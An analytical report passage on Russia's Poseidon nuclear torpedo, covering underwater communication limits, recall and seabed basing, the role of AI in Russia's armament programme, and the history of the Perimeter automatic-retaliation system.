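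Designers have the most reason to avoid machine learning in the arming step. Many nuclear weapons contain switches that close only under the conditions of a real launch, such as the acceleration of a missile. A torpedo undergoes no such acceleration, but its designers could require a code entered before launch, followed by a certain water pressure and a minimum distance travelled. Engineers can test every combination of these conditions, whereas a large machine-learning model has too many possible inputs to test them all.

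Russia has not published its rules for any of this. The most worrying gap is what the torpedo would do if it ran aground or got caught in a net far from its target. Its computer might disarm the warhead or set it off, and people living on the nearby coast would have no way of knowing which.

### Radio and sound in seawater

Seawater conducts electricity, and a radio wave passing through it loses energy by driving small currents. The higher the frequency, the faster the wave fades. For ordinary seawater, a good approximation is

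δ ≈ 250 / √f

where f is the frequency in hertz and δ is the depth in metres over which the signal falls to about 37 per cent of its strength. It falls by the same proportion again over each further δ.

Navies send orders to submarines at very low frequencies, between 3,000 and 30,000 hertz. At 20,000 hertz, the signal weakens by a factor of about 2.7 for every 1.8 metres of seawater (the skin depth, δ), so at a depth of 20 metres it is already tens of thousands of times weaker than just below the surface. At 1,000 metres it is undetectable. Submarines receive these signals by rising, or by trailing a long wire or a buoy near the surface. Poseidon could do the same only if it slowed down, because a wire would be hard to keep in place at 70 knots.

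Russia also has a transmitter near Murmansk that works at 82 hertz, where δ is about 28 metres. A receiver might pick up its signal a couple of hundred metres down, but not at depths near 1,000 metres. Such low frequencies carry very little data. A similar American system, now closed, needed about fifteen minutes to send three characters. Three characters are enough to tell a submarine to come up for a longer message, but not to give it a new route.

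Sound travels much farther. Low-frequency sound can cross an ocean and can often be received well at a depth of 1,000 metres. But at about 1,500 metres a second, a signal would take more than an hour to cover the 6,000 kilometres between Kamchatka and San Francisco. Over such distances, sound carries at most tens of bits a second, and often far fewer. Echoes blur the signal, and a torpedo's motion at 70 knots shifts the pitch it receives by about 2.4 per cent. A short coded order could still get through if the torpedo were moving slowly, but every navy in that ocean could pick up the transmission.

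A message to Poseidon reveals the transmitter's location but not the torpedo's. Replying is more dangerous for the torpedo because an acoustic reply would help nearby ships find it, and a radio reply would require an antenna at the surface. Poseidon's designers therefore have good reason to make it receive messages without ever replying.

### Could Russia call it back?

Nobody outside Russia knows whether Poseidon can receive orders after launch. Baird Maritime's *Russia begins trials of nuclear-powered underwater drone* says, without citing a source, that submarines can recover it as well as launch it, which would require some way of calling it back. A support ship can collect a test vehicle that has stopped and floated up, so recovery after a test is little evidence that Poseidon could be recalled in a war.

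| Weapon | Time from launch to arrival | Can leaders recall or redirect it? | How would they learn that it was lost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomber | Hours | Yes, by radio to the crew, until it releases its weapons | The crew reports trouble or fails to return |
| Intercontinental missile | About half an hour | No | Radar or satellites may see it fail |
| Crewed submarine | Weeks or months on patrol before it fires | Yes, until it fires | It stops making contact or fails to return |
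| Poseidon | Hours to more than a week | Unknown, and difficult at depth | Possibly never |

Russia cannot tell a Poseidon lying broken on the seabed from one still on its way to New York, because neither sends a signal. If Russia and the United States agreed to a ceasefire, Russia could not say for certain how many of its torpedoes were still running.

Horowitz and colleagues calculate that Poseidon, at 70 knots, would take about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait between Greenland and Iceland, and about 57 hours from the Barents Sea. Even from near Bermuda, it would take more than ten hours, so governments could be negotiating for hours with a nuclear strike already on the way.

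Recall would help, but a receiver can fail, and an enemy can attack it. An adversary who obtained the codes could stop the whole force or perhaps redirect it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that cutting a vehicle off from all communication removes some of these vulnerabilities but also makes recall impossible. Someone could still plant malicious software during maintenance.

Even with a perfect receiver, Russia would have to decide what Poseidon should do when it receives no orders. The torpedo could continue unless ordered to stop, or it could halt at some point in the ocean and go on only if it receives a second order. Requiring a second order is far safer after a mistaken launch, but it would let an enemy stop the weapon by destroying Russia's transmitters, which is the kind of attack a second-strike weapon is supposed to survive. Russia has aircraft that can trail a very long antenna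 and transmit if the stations on land are gone, though those could be lost too. A government worried about decapitation would probably let Poseidon continue by default, and then a recall order would have to reach every torpedo in time to stop a mistaken attack.

### Waiting on the seabed

Some reports describe a version of Poseidon called Skif, which would lie in a container on the seabed until a signal started it. Lenta.ru relayed a similar description that Dmitry Boltenkov gave Izvestia, of a torpedo waiting motionless in the ocean, but this was his opinion, not a navy announcement.

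The evidence for Skif is weak. Hruby considered the reports rare and not fully corroborated, and left the idea out of her main analysis. Covert Shores' *Russian Poseidon Intercontinental Nuclear-Powered Nuclear-Armed Autonomous Torpedo* calls them "reports and rumors" and traces some of them to Russian television and press coverage from 2013. But the pictures and discussion in that coverage suggest a ballistic missile, as does a 2017 report in which a former Russian air force chief said that seabed missiles called Skif were already in service. Later accounts may have conflated two different weapons.

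Other Russian experts describe more ordinary submarine patrols. A Chinese version of the Izvestia article says at least one submarine armed with Poseidons would need to be on patrol at all times. Alexander Stepanov, a Russian security expert quoted by Life.ru in July 2026, did not rule out several such submarines being on duty at once. Their crews would guard the torpedoes until launch.

Seabed storage would also be difficult in practice. Covert Shores notes that a surface ship could lay the containers more easily than a submarine could, but that anyone watching the ship might learn their location. The containers would also need a secure link to receive the launch order. Ordinary radio would not reach them in deep water. A cable to the shore would work, but an enemy could cut it or follow it to the weapon. Sound could carry the order without a cable, but the containers would pick up false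 signals and natural noise as well.

The reactor may make a long wait even harder. One suggested coolant is a mixture of lead and bismuth, which is solid below about 125°C. Water near the ocean floor is only a few degrees above freezing, so the container would have to keep the metal hot for months or years, or melt it before the reactor could start. This problem doesn't rule out a long wait, because some other liquid metals stay molten in the cold and the reactor may not use liquid metal at all.

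A treaty that came into force in 1972 bans nuclear weapons on the seabed beyond 12 nautical miles from the coast. Russia could still place them in its own coastal waters, where its navy could guard them and run a cable to them. Russia might also argue that a torpedo hovering in the water is not on the seabed.

If Russia did base Poseidons on the seabed, their time at sea would no longer be limited to the days they need to reach a target. A crew watches over a Poseidon in a submarine until someone orders its launch, but one on the seabed would be unattended in peacetime, including during storms, software faults and political crises. A single false signal could activate it. No public evidence links such weapons to Perimeter, the Soviet-built system for sending launch orders if leaders are killed.

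### The argument about nuclear weapons without crews

Horowitz and colleagues distinguish the platform that launches a nuclear weapon from the delivery vehicle that carries the warhead to its target. A platform such as a submarine normally returns after launching its weapons, while a missile or torpedo does not. Delivery vehicles have operated without crews for decades, but platforms have nearly always had people aboard.

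The main worry is a nuclear-armed platform that patrols with nobody aboard, because its government has handed part of the decision to start a nuclear war to a communications link and a computer. The computer can be programmed to return the platform to base if the link breaks, but this may fail too. In 2011 an American RQ-170 spy drone came down in Iran, and Iran obtained its technology. If the drone had been carrying a nuclear warhead, Iran would have obtained that as well.

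There is also no crew to pull out a cable when the software goes wrong. In the worst case Horowitz and colleagues consider, a third party takes control of one state's weapon and uses it to attack another state, which then retaliates against the wrong country. They think this is less likely than simple loss or malfunction.

Capture would be harder at the bottom of the ocean than in the Iranian desert, but it is possible. In 1974 the CIA raised part of a sunken Soviet submarine from about 5,000 metres. A container in shallower water would be an easier target if an enemy had learned its position.

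Horowitz and colleagues expect states to judge these dangers differently. A state that fears losing its whole arsenal in a first strike may consider an occasional malfunction the smaller danger, while one that is confident it could retaliate after a first strike gains little from an uncrewed platform and has strong reason to avoid an accident. Uncrewed aircraft could also stay up longer, having already flown for 80 hours when the longest B-2 bomber missions had lasted 40. Horowitz and colleagues add that a leader who fears a coup may want machines because fewer officers would then have to be trusted with the weapons.

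This reasoning only partly fits Russia. Russia worries about American missile defence, which Poseidon would avoid by travelling underwater. But a torpedo can strike only coasts and ships, so Horowitz and colleagues conclude that even a very reliable one would add little to Russia's overall deterrent. That small gain does not seem to justify leaving it unattended on the seabed. Keeping it in a crewed submarine would conceal it less well but avoid most of the risks they describe.

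### If the war has already begun

Much of this would matter less once a general nuclear war was under way. Richard Connolly of the British defence institute RUSI argues that Russia would use Poseidon only then, according to Slovenske novice's *V Belem morju izplula »podmornica sodnega dne«, nosi lahko več jedrskih konic*. Portal Obronny relays the view that Russia would fire it only after using up its submarine-launched missiles. By then hundreds of warheads would have exploded, and a torpedo that went off course would add very little to the disaster.

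The reply works well for Poseidons that stay in their submarines until such a war, but less well if leaders launch them because they wrongly believe that one has begun, or if the war stops while the torpedoes are still at sea. It also does not cover attacks on aircraft carriers, which Putin has named as targets. Horowitz and colleagues think that Russian leaders might be more willing to use a nuclear weapon at sea if they trusted it to get through. In that case, Poseidon could be one of the first nuclear weapons fired, and an error could turn a limited war into a general one.

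Nor does the reply apply to a weapon waiting on the seabed, since its risks begin on the day the navy puts it there.

Accidents can also happen without a launch order. Russia's Burevestnik, a cruise missile with a nuclear engine, has failed nearly a dozen tests, according to Kristensen and colleagues. After one failed test, the missile was lost at sea, and an attempt to recover it in 2019 killed five scientists and two soldiers. Poseidon's reactor poses a similar problem whenever a test goes wrong, even with no warhead aboard.

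### Burevestnik, Haeil and American bombers

The Burevestnik missile is the Russian weapon most similar to Poseidon. The US Defense Intelligence Agency has said that it could fly for several days (Washington Times, 2024). TWZ reports that Russia announced a first long-range test of Burevestnik two days before the Poseidon test of October 2025. The chief of the Russian general staff said that the missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours.

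Like Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik would have to navigate a very long distance without a crew. But because it flies through air, where radio works, Russia could recall or redirect it far more easily if the designers included a receiver. Flying also makes it easier to detect and shoot down. If its engine failed over land, the reactor would crash there instead of sinking.

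North Korea's Haeil is an underwater drone, smaller than Poseidon, that the country says can carry a nuclear warhead. State media reported in March 2023 that one had spent more than 59 hours underwater at depths of 80 to 150 metres. The next month they reported that a second version had travelled 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours, an average of 14 kilometres an hour. South Korea's military said the claims were probably exaggerated or false. If they are true, Haeil could reach South Korean and Japanese ports but not cross the Pacific. It would still spend days out of easy radio contact, and North Korea has more reason than Russia to doubt that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack.

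The US Air Force has been much more cautious about its own nuclear platforms. Its new B-21 bomber will reportedly be able to fly with or without a crew. But in 2016 General Robin Rand, who then commanded the American nuclear bombers, said that the plan was for a crewed aircraft and that he liked having a "man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions. He preferred a crew even though commanders can reach an aircraft by radio for most of its flight, which would make remote control work better for a bomber than for a torpedo. Horowitz and colleagues judged in 2019 that the United States was very unlikely to fly the B-21 uncrewed with nuclear weapons. By contrast, a Russian air force general said in 2012 that Russia could field an uncrewed nuclear bomber in the 2040s.

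## Why Russia's armament programme puts AI and nuclear forces together

Russia buys its weapons under ten-year state armament programmes, which the president approves about every five years. The programmes are secret. What the public knows about the 2027–2036 programme comes from speeches and a short Kremlin note, so their exact wording matters.

### What officials announced

Defence Minister Andrei Belousov gave the fullest account of the programme at his ministry's annual board meeting on 17 December 2025. The transcript appears in German and Russian in DGKSP's *Russlands militärpolitisches Fazit 2025* (2026). Belousov listed the programme's high-priority systems: strategic nuclear forces, space systems, air defence, communications, electronic warfare and command systems, uncrewed and robotic systems, and weapons based on fundamentally new technologies. Together these take almost half of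 the programme's spending, but that figure does not show the nuclear share separately.

Nine days later, the Kremlin issued its note ahead of a meeting that Putin held on the programme. The Kremlin planned "to make wide use of innovative technologies, including Artificial Intelligence", according to the translation in TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025). The next sentence of the note repeats Belousov's list of priority areas almost word for word. AI and nuclear forces therefore appear close together, but the note does not connect them. It describes AI as a technology for use throughout the programme, and nuclear forces and uncrewed systems as funding priorities. Nothing that Russia has published about the programme gives AI a role in deciding on a nuclear launch.

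Putin came closer to connecting AI with the nuclear forces in his own speech on 17 December, when he told the board to expand the use of AI in command systems and autonomous combat systems. "Command systems" could mean anything from a platoon leader's tablet to the links with missile submarines. As examples, Belousov said that in 2026 troops would test an advisory system for tactical-level commanders and receive many times more drones with automatic target tracking and autonomous navigation. He discussed the nuclear forces separately, describing new submarines, bombers and missiles without mentioning AI. But he also said that AI would speed up commanders' decisions at all levels, which does not rule out the nuclear forces.

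On 18 September 2026, according to Interfax, Putin called the nuclear triad an unconditional priority, "as before", and promised special attention to uncrewed systems. Interfax also reported that he said work on AI would continue under the programme, and then moved the meeting behind closed doors. His remarks describe a continuing policy and contain no hint of a new plan to combine AI and nuclear forces.

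Афанасьев reported that the programme was still a draft at that meeting, and by early December there was no public report that Putin had signed it. The federal budget for 2027–2029, which he signed on 30 November, is a separate law.

### Where Russia's nuclear forces use AI

The best-documented uses are in guarding bases. The Moscow Times' *Russian Rocket Troops Get Heavily Armed Robot* (2016) describes a small tractor with machine guns and a grenade launcher that can detect targets in the dark. The Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based missiles, had just finished testing it. In December 2025 their commander, Sergei Karakayev, said their drone fleet had more than doubled in a year, according to TASS's *Russia’s Strategic Missile Forces to be equipped with modern UAVs* (2025). He expected later models to fly reconnaissance and strike missions. It is unclear how much of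 this equipment uses machine learning, since a heat sensor with a fixed rule can also detect an intruder. A guard robot that misjudged a target might kill a soldier or a civilian, but it could not launch a missile.

Shakirov (2023), in *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, describes Russian research on a model for diagnosing faults in the rocket forces' equipment. The model identifies which symptoms matter most and gives each a weight. He also relays a Russian account of a real missile launch in which the early-warning system's radars and command posts detected the launch, and staff analysed the missile's flight before deciding whether the detection was valid.

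Knowt's *Russian thinking on AI integration*, a set of study notes on Shakirov's report, identifies the missile as a North Korean one launched in March 2022. According to the notes, Karakayev has described the system that delivers launch orders as automated but not automatic, meaning it needs human input. The notes also report a strong consensus among Russian military scholars that AI should never exclude people from the control of nuclear weapons. Study notes are weak evidence, though their account of early warning agrees with Shakirov's. Even an accurate quotation would show only how Russian officers describe the system in public.

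The project closest to judging an attack is in air defence. Defense News (2024) reported that Russia was developing AI for the S-500, an anti-missile system, to assess the threat from a ballistic missile attack and predict the damage. A false alarm there might waste an interceptor. It would be far more dangerous if the same assessment also went to the people deciding whether to retaliate, but there is no public evidence that Russia plans this.

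Any further link between AI and Russia's nuclear forces is inferred. Samuel Bendett, an analyst quoted by Fox News, expects the nuclear forces to take part in Russia's wider adoption of AI, alongside analysis by human operators. This forecast is reasonable, since the military is introducing AI almost everywhere else. However, the Russian defence expert Sergei Smyslov told Defense News that industry would develop AI for fast-moving products "where errors are not so critical", such as artillery shells and drones, whereas errors in nuclear command are highly critical. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare* reports that Russia has written many common technical standards for its command systems, but that institutional problems still keep it from connecting those systems.

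### Missile defence

Officials have not explained why they want AI and nuclear forces in the same programme, so most accounts of their motives are guesses. Missile defence is an exception, because Belousov mentioned it when he described the programme to the board. He said the new programme sets targets for what the armed forces must be able to do, whereas earlier ones counted weapons, and his example for the nuclear forces was overcoming an adversary's missile defence.

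Kristensen and colleagues write that Russian leaders have long been convinced that American missile defence will one day threaten their ability to retaliate. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to a small number of interceptors each, so that neither could block the other's retaliation. The United States left the treaty in 2002. When Putin unveiled Poseidon in 2018, he presented it and several other new weapons as Russia's answer.

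The trouble with this argument is that Russia's existing missiles can already overwhelm American defences. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia has about 892 warheads deployed on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines, or 1,596 in all. The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California designed to stop intercontinental missiles. The number of warheads that would get through after an American first strike is roughly

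A = N × s − K

where N is the number deployed, s the share that survives the strike and K the number intercepted. Suppose the strike destroyed 90 per cent of Russia's missile warheads and every interceptor then hit a different one. About 116 would still arrive. To stop them all, the United States would have to destroy more than 97 per cent on the ground or in port. In practice it would do worse, because the interceptors have missed in many of their tests, crews would probably fire several at each warhead, and Russian missiles can release decoys.

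Russian planners can reply that they are buying weapons for 2036. In 2025 President Donald Trump announced Golden Dome, a much larger defence that is supposed to include interceptors in space. If a future system could stop 500 warheads, almost a third of Russia's force would have to survive a first strike before any got through. That would be a serious problem, but the United States has not yet built such a system, and Russia could respond more simply than with a nuclear torpedo, by loading more warheads on the missiles and bombers it already has. Kristensen and colleagues calculate that this could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent.

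Fear of missile defence therefore explains why Russia might want Poseidon, even if the fear is exaggerated. It explains an interest in AI much less well, because a torpedo gets past interceptors by travelling underwater, whatever software it runs.

### Finding mobile missiles and submarines

Tracking also matters in the formula, because the share that survives, s, depends on how many launchers the attacker can find. Russia drives many of its land-based missiles around on large trucks and hides others in submarines. In 2018 Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND, an American research institute, drew on workshops with nuclear and AI experts to examine how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war. One of their main concerns was that AI could help a state find such launchers by combining data from many sensors. They argued that even a modest improvement could be dangerous, because a government only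 has to believe that its enemy can find its missiles. They also thought that better intelligence could calm a crisis by showing each side what the other was really doing.

In 2017, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made the broader argument that more accurate weapons and better sensors were already making it harder for states to keep their nuclear forces safe by hiding them. A SIPRI paper that Transcend republished as *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* likewise lists conventional weapons that could attack nuclear forces among the weapons AI might improve.

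According to Shakirov, some Russian authors also fear that drones with AI could attack nuclear forces or command sites. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and destroyed or damaged strategic bombers at several air bases. The attack probably made this fear harder to dismiss in Moscow, although it does not show that anyone could find a missile launcher in a forest, because the bombers were parked in the open.

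Missile launchers are hard to find because there are so many other trucks. A program that recognised 95 of 100 launchers and mistook only one ordinary truck in a thousand for a launcher would, after examining 500,000 trucks, produce 500 false targets along with the 95 real ones. The five launchers it missed, with four warheads each, could still destroy 20 targets.

Launchers can also move while the attacker's missile is in the air. At 40 kilometres an hour, a launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after a half-hour flight. If one warhead wrecks launchers within 5 kilometres, the attacker would need at least 16 to cover that circle. The attacker would need fewer if the launcher kept to roads, or if a nearby submarine fired the missile and left the launcher less time to move. But better image recognition can't show where a launcher went after the last picture was taken. The attacker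 would have to strike while launchers were parked, or use aircraft or drones that could follow them.

Submarines are even harder to find because Russia's missile submarines can patrol in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where Russian ships and aircraft protect them. AI may help an analyst pick out a faint sound in a noisy recording, but only if a sensor has been placed close enough to record it.

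For these reasons, the United States is unlikely to suddenly become able to track the whole Russian force, at least in the near future. A Russian planner could accept this argument and still worry, because Russia cannot inspect American software to see how good it is. The planner could respond with more decoys and more frequent movement, which would make a first strike harder without making an accident much more likely. Planning to fire sooner would greatly increase the risk of an accident and would not make a first strike harder.

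Poseidon is an odd answer to this fear, because it is launched from a few large submarines. If the United States learned to track Russia's missile submarines, it could probably track these as well.

### Decapitation and short warning

In 2024 Russia expanded its official list of conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. According to Kristensen and colleagues, one condition is an attack on critical state or military infrastructure that would disrupt the nuclear forces' response, and another is reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies. The first suggests concern about decapitation, and the second keeps open the option of launching on warning.

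Russia's safeguards may add to the concern. Only Putin, Belousov and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, are thought to have the briefcases used to authorise a nuclear strike. An order from Putin reportedly needs the agreement of one of the other two. This protects the country against a rash president, but it also means an enemy could try to paralyse the system by killing very few people.

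Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a machine that passes on launch orders, to reduce that danger. But such a machine has to be right about whether the leaders are dead, and even without it, an enemy who planned to kill them could not be sure of succeeding. Russia could also protect its leaders with deep bunkers and command aircraft, or authorise officers in advance to act if Moscow is destroyed. Advance authorisation risks an unauthorised launch, but the officers could at least ask questions before acting.

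Machine learning also seems unlikely to contribute much to passing on an order. The system needs transmitters that survive and a rule that engineers can test in advance. Machine learning might help route messages through a damaged network, but Russia would have little reason to let it decide whether an order exists.

Machine learning could more plausibly help with short warning times. Belousov told the board that NATO was actively preparing to use intermediate-range missiles, which could reach western Russia in far less time than missiles from the United States. Russia keeps its silo and submarine missiles ready to launch within minutes. Software that sorted radar data faster might give Russia's leaders a little more time.

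But Russia could gain far more time by being willing to absorb an attack before retaliating. Poseidon should make that easier if it works as Putin has promised, so Russia's case for the torpedo weakens its case for using faster machines to warn of attacks. A government that does not fully trust either might still want both.

### Crews, rivals and prestige

The most ordinary motive may be to replace people. Missile bases are remote, and guarding them takes many soldiers. *A budget for a fifth year of war* (Cooper, 2026) describes an acute labour shortage in Russia in 2024 and reports that unemployment was still only 2.2 per cent in mid-2025. Belousov admitted that few young people find a military education attractive. Robots and drones could guard the bases in the cold without being relieved, but they need technicians, who are also scarce. Pavel Luzin, a researcher on the Russian military,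 told Defense News that the best graduates tend not to join the defence ministry's research institutes.

Endurance matters more for Poseidon, because no crew could live for a week beside a reactor in a hull less than two metres wide. This is a reason to build the torpedo without a crew, but it does not require the torpedo to learn or choose targets.

Russia may also fear falling behind. Saltini (2023), in *AI and Nuclear Command, Control and Communications*, argues that this fear and the hope of a strategic advantage could push the major nuclear powers into a race to put AI in their command systems, even though they know the risks. The fear is reasonable where AI would help a rival find or shoot down Russian weapons. It makes less sense where AI merely helps American officers run their own command system. Faster briefings for those officers, for example, do not destroy Russian submarines,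 and copying the technology could give Russia new software faults without strengthening its deterrent.

Poseidon might have bargaining value. New START, which expired in February 2026, did not limit it, so Russia could offer to give it up in return for limits on missile defence. So far there is little sign that the United States is interested. It rejected Russia's offer to go on observing the treaty's central limits, as Kristensen and colleagues note. AI would be even harder to trade, because verifying what software a country has deleted is harder than counting its submarines.

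Kristensen and colleagues list prestige and parity with the United States among the motives for Russia's nuclear modernisation. Putin often speaks in these terms. In TASS's *Special op lessons, cutting-edge technologies*, he says that 95 per cent of the weapons in Russia's strategic nuclear forces are modern, a higher share than in any other nuclear power. Prestige probably helps explain why he announces Poseidon tests himself. But prestige alone is a weak explanation for years of work on submarines and a base, especially since Russia could also have gained prestige by spending the money on missiles.

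The arms industry has its own reasons to promote new weapons. Golts (2026) writes in *Russia's military-industrial complex* that most Russian military products come from monopolies, which overcharge without hesitation. Their managers have repeatedly announced advanced weapons that never reached mass production. The AI label may also help them promote weapons. In 2024, officials presented a ten-year defence plan with a separate section on AI, but had not yet said how much money it would receive. A design bureau that wanted some of that money would have good reason to describe its products as using AI. This could plausibly explain why AI appears so widely in Russian plans, but no public document shows a company citing AI to win money for Poseidon or nuclear command.

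### How much Poseidon adds

Putin told the board in December 2025 that Poseidon and the Burevestnik missile would secure strategic parity for Russia for decades. This is hard to believe, because the 24 torpedoes that four submarines could carry would equal only 1.3 per cent of the 1,796 strategic warheads that Kristensen and colleagues think Russia has deployed. A single Borei-class submarine can carry 16 missiles with up to six warheads each, or 96 in all. The Sevmash shipyard builds both the Borei submarines and Poseidon's carriers, so work on the carriers takes up space and skilled labour that could be used to build more Borei submarines.

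Poseidon can also hit far fewer targets, because it can reach only coasts and ships. It cannot threaten American missile silos, which makes it a poor weapon for starting a war. It is also less alarming in this respect, since the United States need not fear that Poseidon would disarm it in a surprise attack.

Poseidon's defenders can answer that deterrence does not depend on matching the enemy warhead for warhead. No American president would accept the loss of a dozen ports, so even 24 torpedoes might be enough if everything else failed. The torpedoes would also fail for different reasons than missiles would, since a breakthrough in space-based interceptors would not affect them. The United States might have to spend a great deal on new underwater sensors to guard against them.

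Poseidon's value as insurance depends on how likely Russia's other nuclear forces are to fail at once. Russia would have to lose nearly all its missiles to a first strike and interceptors, and lose its bombers and cruise missiles as well, while the submarines carrying Poseidon survived. This is possible, but the case is so narrow that Horowitz and colleagues still seem right to conclude that the torpedo adds little to Russia's deterrent. Poseidon is better understood as a small special-purpose force for threatening coasts. Even the submarine Belgorod has a second role, carrying small submersibles for work on the seabed.

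### Money, chips and delays

Russia will spend a record amount on defence in 2027, according to Meduza's *Putin signs Russia’s 2027–2029 budget, which allocates a record 17.1 trillion rubles* (2026). Anews' *Russia allocates more than a third of 2027 federal spending to defense* (2026) puts this at 35.2 per cent of federal spending. Much of it will go to the war in Ukraine if the war continues. Belousov said the war would take more than 11 trillion roubles in 2025, or over 80 per cent of the defence budget, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia reveals war costs hit 80% of defense budget in rare admission* (2025). That left less than 20 per cent for everything else, including new nuclear weapons.

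TASS's *Russian Defense Ministry operates under severe financial constraints this year* (2025) reports that Belousov described austerity in the ministry's spending not directly connected with the fighting. Cooper finds that the ministry also saved on arms purchases, and that the government planned to cut total military spending from about 16 trillion roubles in 2025 to 14.9 trillion in 2026. He expected the government to amend the 2026 budget, perhaps helped by higher oil prices. Nuclear weapons are probably safer from cuts than most other programmes because Putin consistently puts them first, but Poseidon, as an experimental torpedo, may not be as well protected.

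A shortage of chips limits some kinds of AI more than others. Since 2022, Western export controls have stopped Russia from legally buying the most advanced processors, and its own factories are many years behind. It would struggle to assemble the tens of thousands of processors that a leading American laboratory uses to train a large model. Guiding a drone or sorting radar tracks takes far less computing power, and Ukrainian specialists have found American computing modules in Russian drones despite the controls. A chip shortage is therefore unlikely to keep machine learning out of a torpedo or a warning centre, where shortages of staff and data are bigger obstacles.

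Delays may matter more than either. Russia planned to introduce the Sarmat missile in 2018 but was still testing it in May 2026, when it announced the first known successful flight in four years. According to Golts, the government has also replaced whole armament programmes before they ended, so that nobody had to report failing to finish them. The programme for 2001–2010 was replaced by one for 2006–2015, and that by one for 2011–2020. If the government does this again, a new list of priorities will replace the present one in the early 2030s, and officials may never have to account for what they did with AI.

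## Perimeter and other plans for automatic retaliation

Soviet engineers automated part of the process of ordering a nuclear strike long before Russian officials put artificial intelligence into an armament programme. They built Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, as a backup system that can send launch orders to missiles after an attack has killed the country's leaders or cut off their communications. It needs only sensors, radios and a few rules, not machine learning. Specialists have argued since the early 1990s about how much of it works without human involvement.

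### Who can order a Russian launch

Normally the order comes from the president, who sends it through a communications network called Kazbek. He, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a briefcase that serves as a portable terminal for the network. Ryabikhin (2019) writes in *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* that the missile forces receive permission to fire when codes arrive from at least two of the three briefcases. Read literally, that rule would let the minister and the chief of the general staff authorise a launch without the president. Kristensen and colleagues describe a different rule, under which the order has to come from Putin himself, and outsiders cannot check which rule the equipment enforces.

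The order has to pass two other checks, according to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in Pavel Podvig's reference book on Russian nuclear weapons. The president must first issue a preliminary command, which connects the network so it can carry a launch order. The early-warning system must then report a missile attack before the launch order can go out. If Russia wanted to strike first, there would be no attack to report, so the president and the defence minister would have to tell the general staff's command post to create the signal by hand. These requirements make a launch by mistake less likely and keep a president from starting a nuclear war alone.

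Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that the Russian and American militaries each held all the codes they needed for an all-out attack. If so, presidential control depended more on the military's obedience than on technical locks.

### Why the Soviet Union wanted a backup

If the few people who can authorise a launch die before sending their codes, there may be nobody left with the authority to fire the surviving missiles.

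Successive American presidents dealt with this danger by giving generals and admirals conditional authority to launch, according to declassified documents described by Blair (2014). In his 1993 article, Blair wrote that the conditions were a loss of contact with national leaders and signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, and he presumed that the arrangement was still in force. Soviet leaders refused to delegate because their political system depended on control from the top, so they dug deep bunkers and built a machine instead.

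They also seriously expected an American attack. Nearly all the former Soviet officials interviewed by a Pentagon contractor said they had believed that the United States was preparing to strike first (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009, *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*). The military also could not count on its own leader. During an exercise in 1972, Leonid Brezhnev trembled when the time came to press a button, and asked his defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. He did very little after a massive stroke in 1976.

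Blair dates the design of Perimeter to the 1970s, before the United States began to deploy Pershing II missiles in late 1983. Popular accounts often describe Perimeter as a response to these missiles, which could reach the western Soviet Union from West Germany in about ten minutes. The missiles may have made a backup seem more urgent.

### How Perimeter works

Perimeter is normally off. In a crisis, or after the first signs of an attack, the president can authorise retaliation in advance. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* says that a command centre may then order a launch with its own codes if its equipment has lost contact with the president and sensors have recorded nuclear explosions on the country's territory. The sensors reportedly measure light, radiation, air pressure and ground movement.

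The American journalist David Hoffman, who wrote the history *The Dead Hand* (2009), says the last step was left to three or four duty officers in a concrete globe deep under a small town outside Moscow. In an interview that Daily Kos (2009) reproduced, he said their checklist required them to establish that the switch was on, that all communication with the Kremlin and the commanders had stopped, and that there was seismic and other evidence of nuclear explosions. If all three conditions were met, they could launch the retaliation.

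They would do it by firing command rockets, which carry radio transmitters in place of warheads. Blair describes a radio bunker about 65 kilometres south of Moscow whose buried low-frequency antenna sends the order to rockets up to 1,000 kilometres away. The rockets fly over the missile fields, broadcasting the launch order and the unlocking codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Missiles in silos can then fire without any action by their crews, and Blair says that truck-mounted missiles can too. The American Emergency Rocket Communications System relied on crews to fire the missiles.

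On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart. Blair learned what had happened from Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The first missile was a command rocket from the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. It relayed a launch order to a heavy missile in Kazakhstan, which left its silo and flew to Kamchatka.

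The test is good evidence that the rockets could deliver an order, but much weaker evidence about what would trigger their launch in a war, because the general staff had started the exercise by sending a message itself.

### Was it ever fully automatic?

The people closest to the system disagree. Three of those in the table are former Soviet officials who spoke to an American research team. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) contains the records of these interviews. Rijmenants (2010), who blogs about the history of secret communications, summarises the interview with Vitalii Kataev.

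| Who | Connection with the system | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Andrian Danilevich | Soviet general | The military explored it, found it too dangerous and unreliable, and stopped work |
| Viktor Surikov | Designed it with his staff | Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected the design, and it "was never realized" |
| Vitalii Kataev | Adviser on the arms industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee | It was one of two ways to launch the command rockets |
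| Bruce Blair | Interviewed designers and operators | A small team carried out mechanical steps, and everything else was automatic |
| David Hoffman | Historian of the system | Planners drew up a version with no people in it, then dropped it as too risky |

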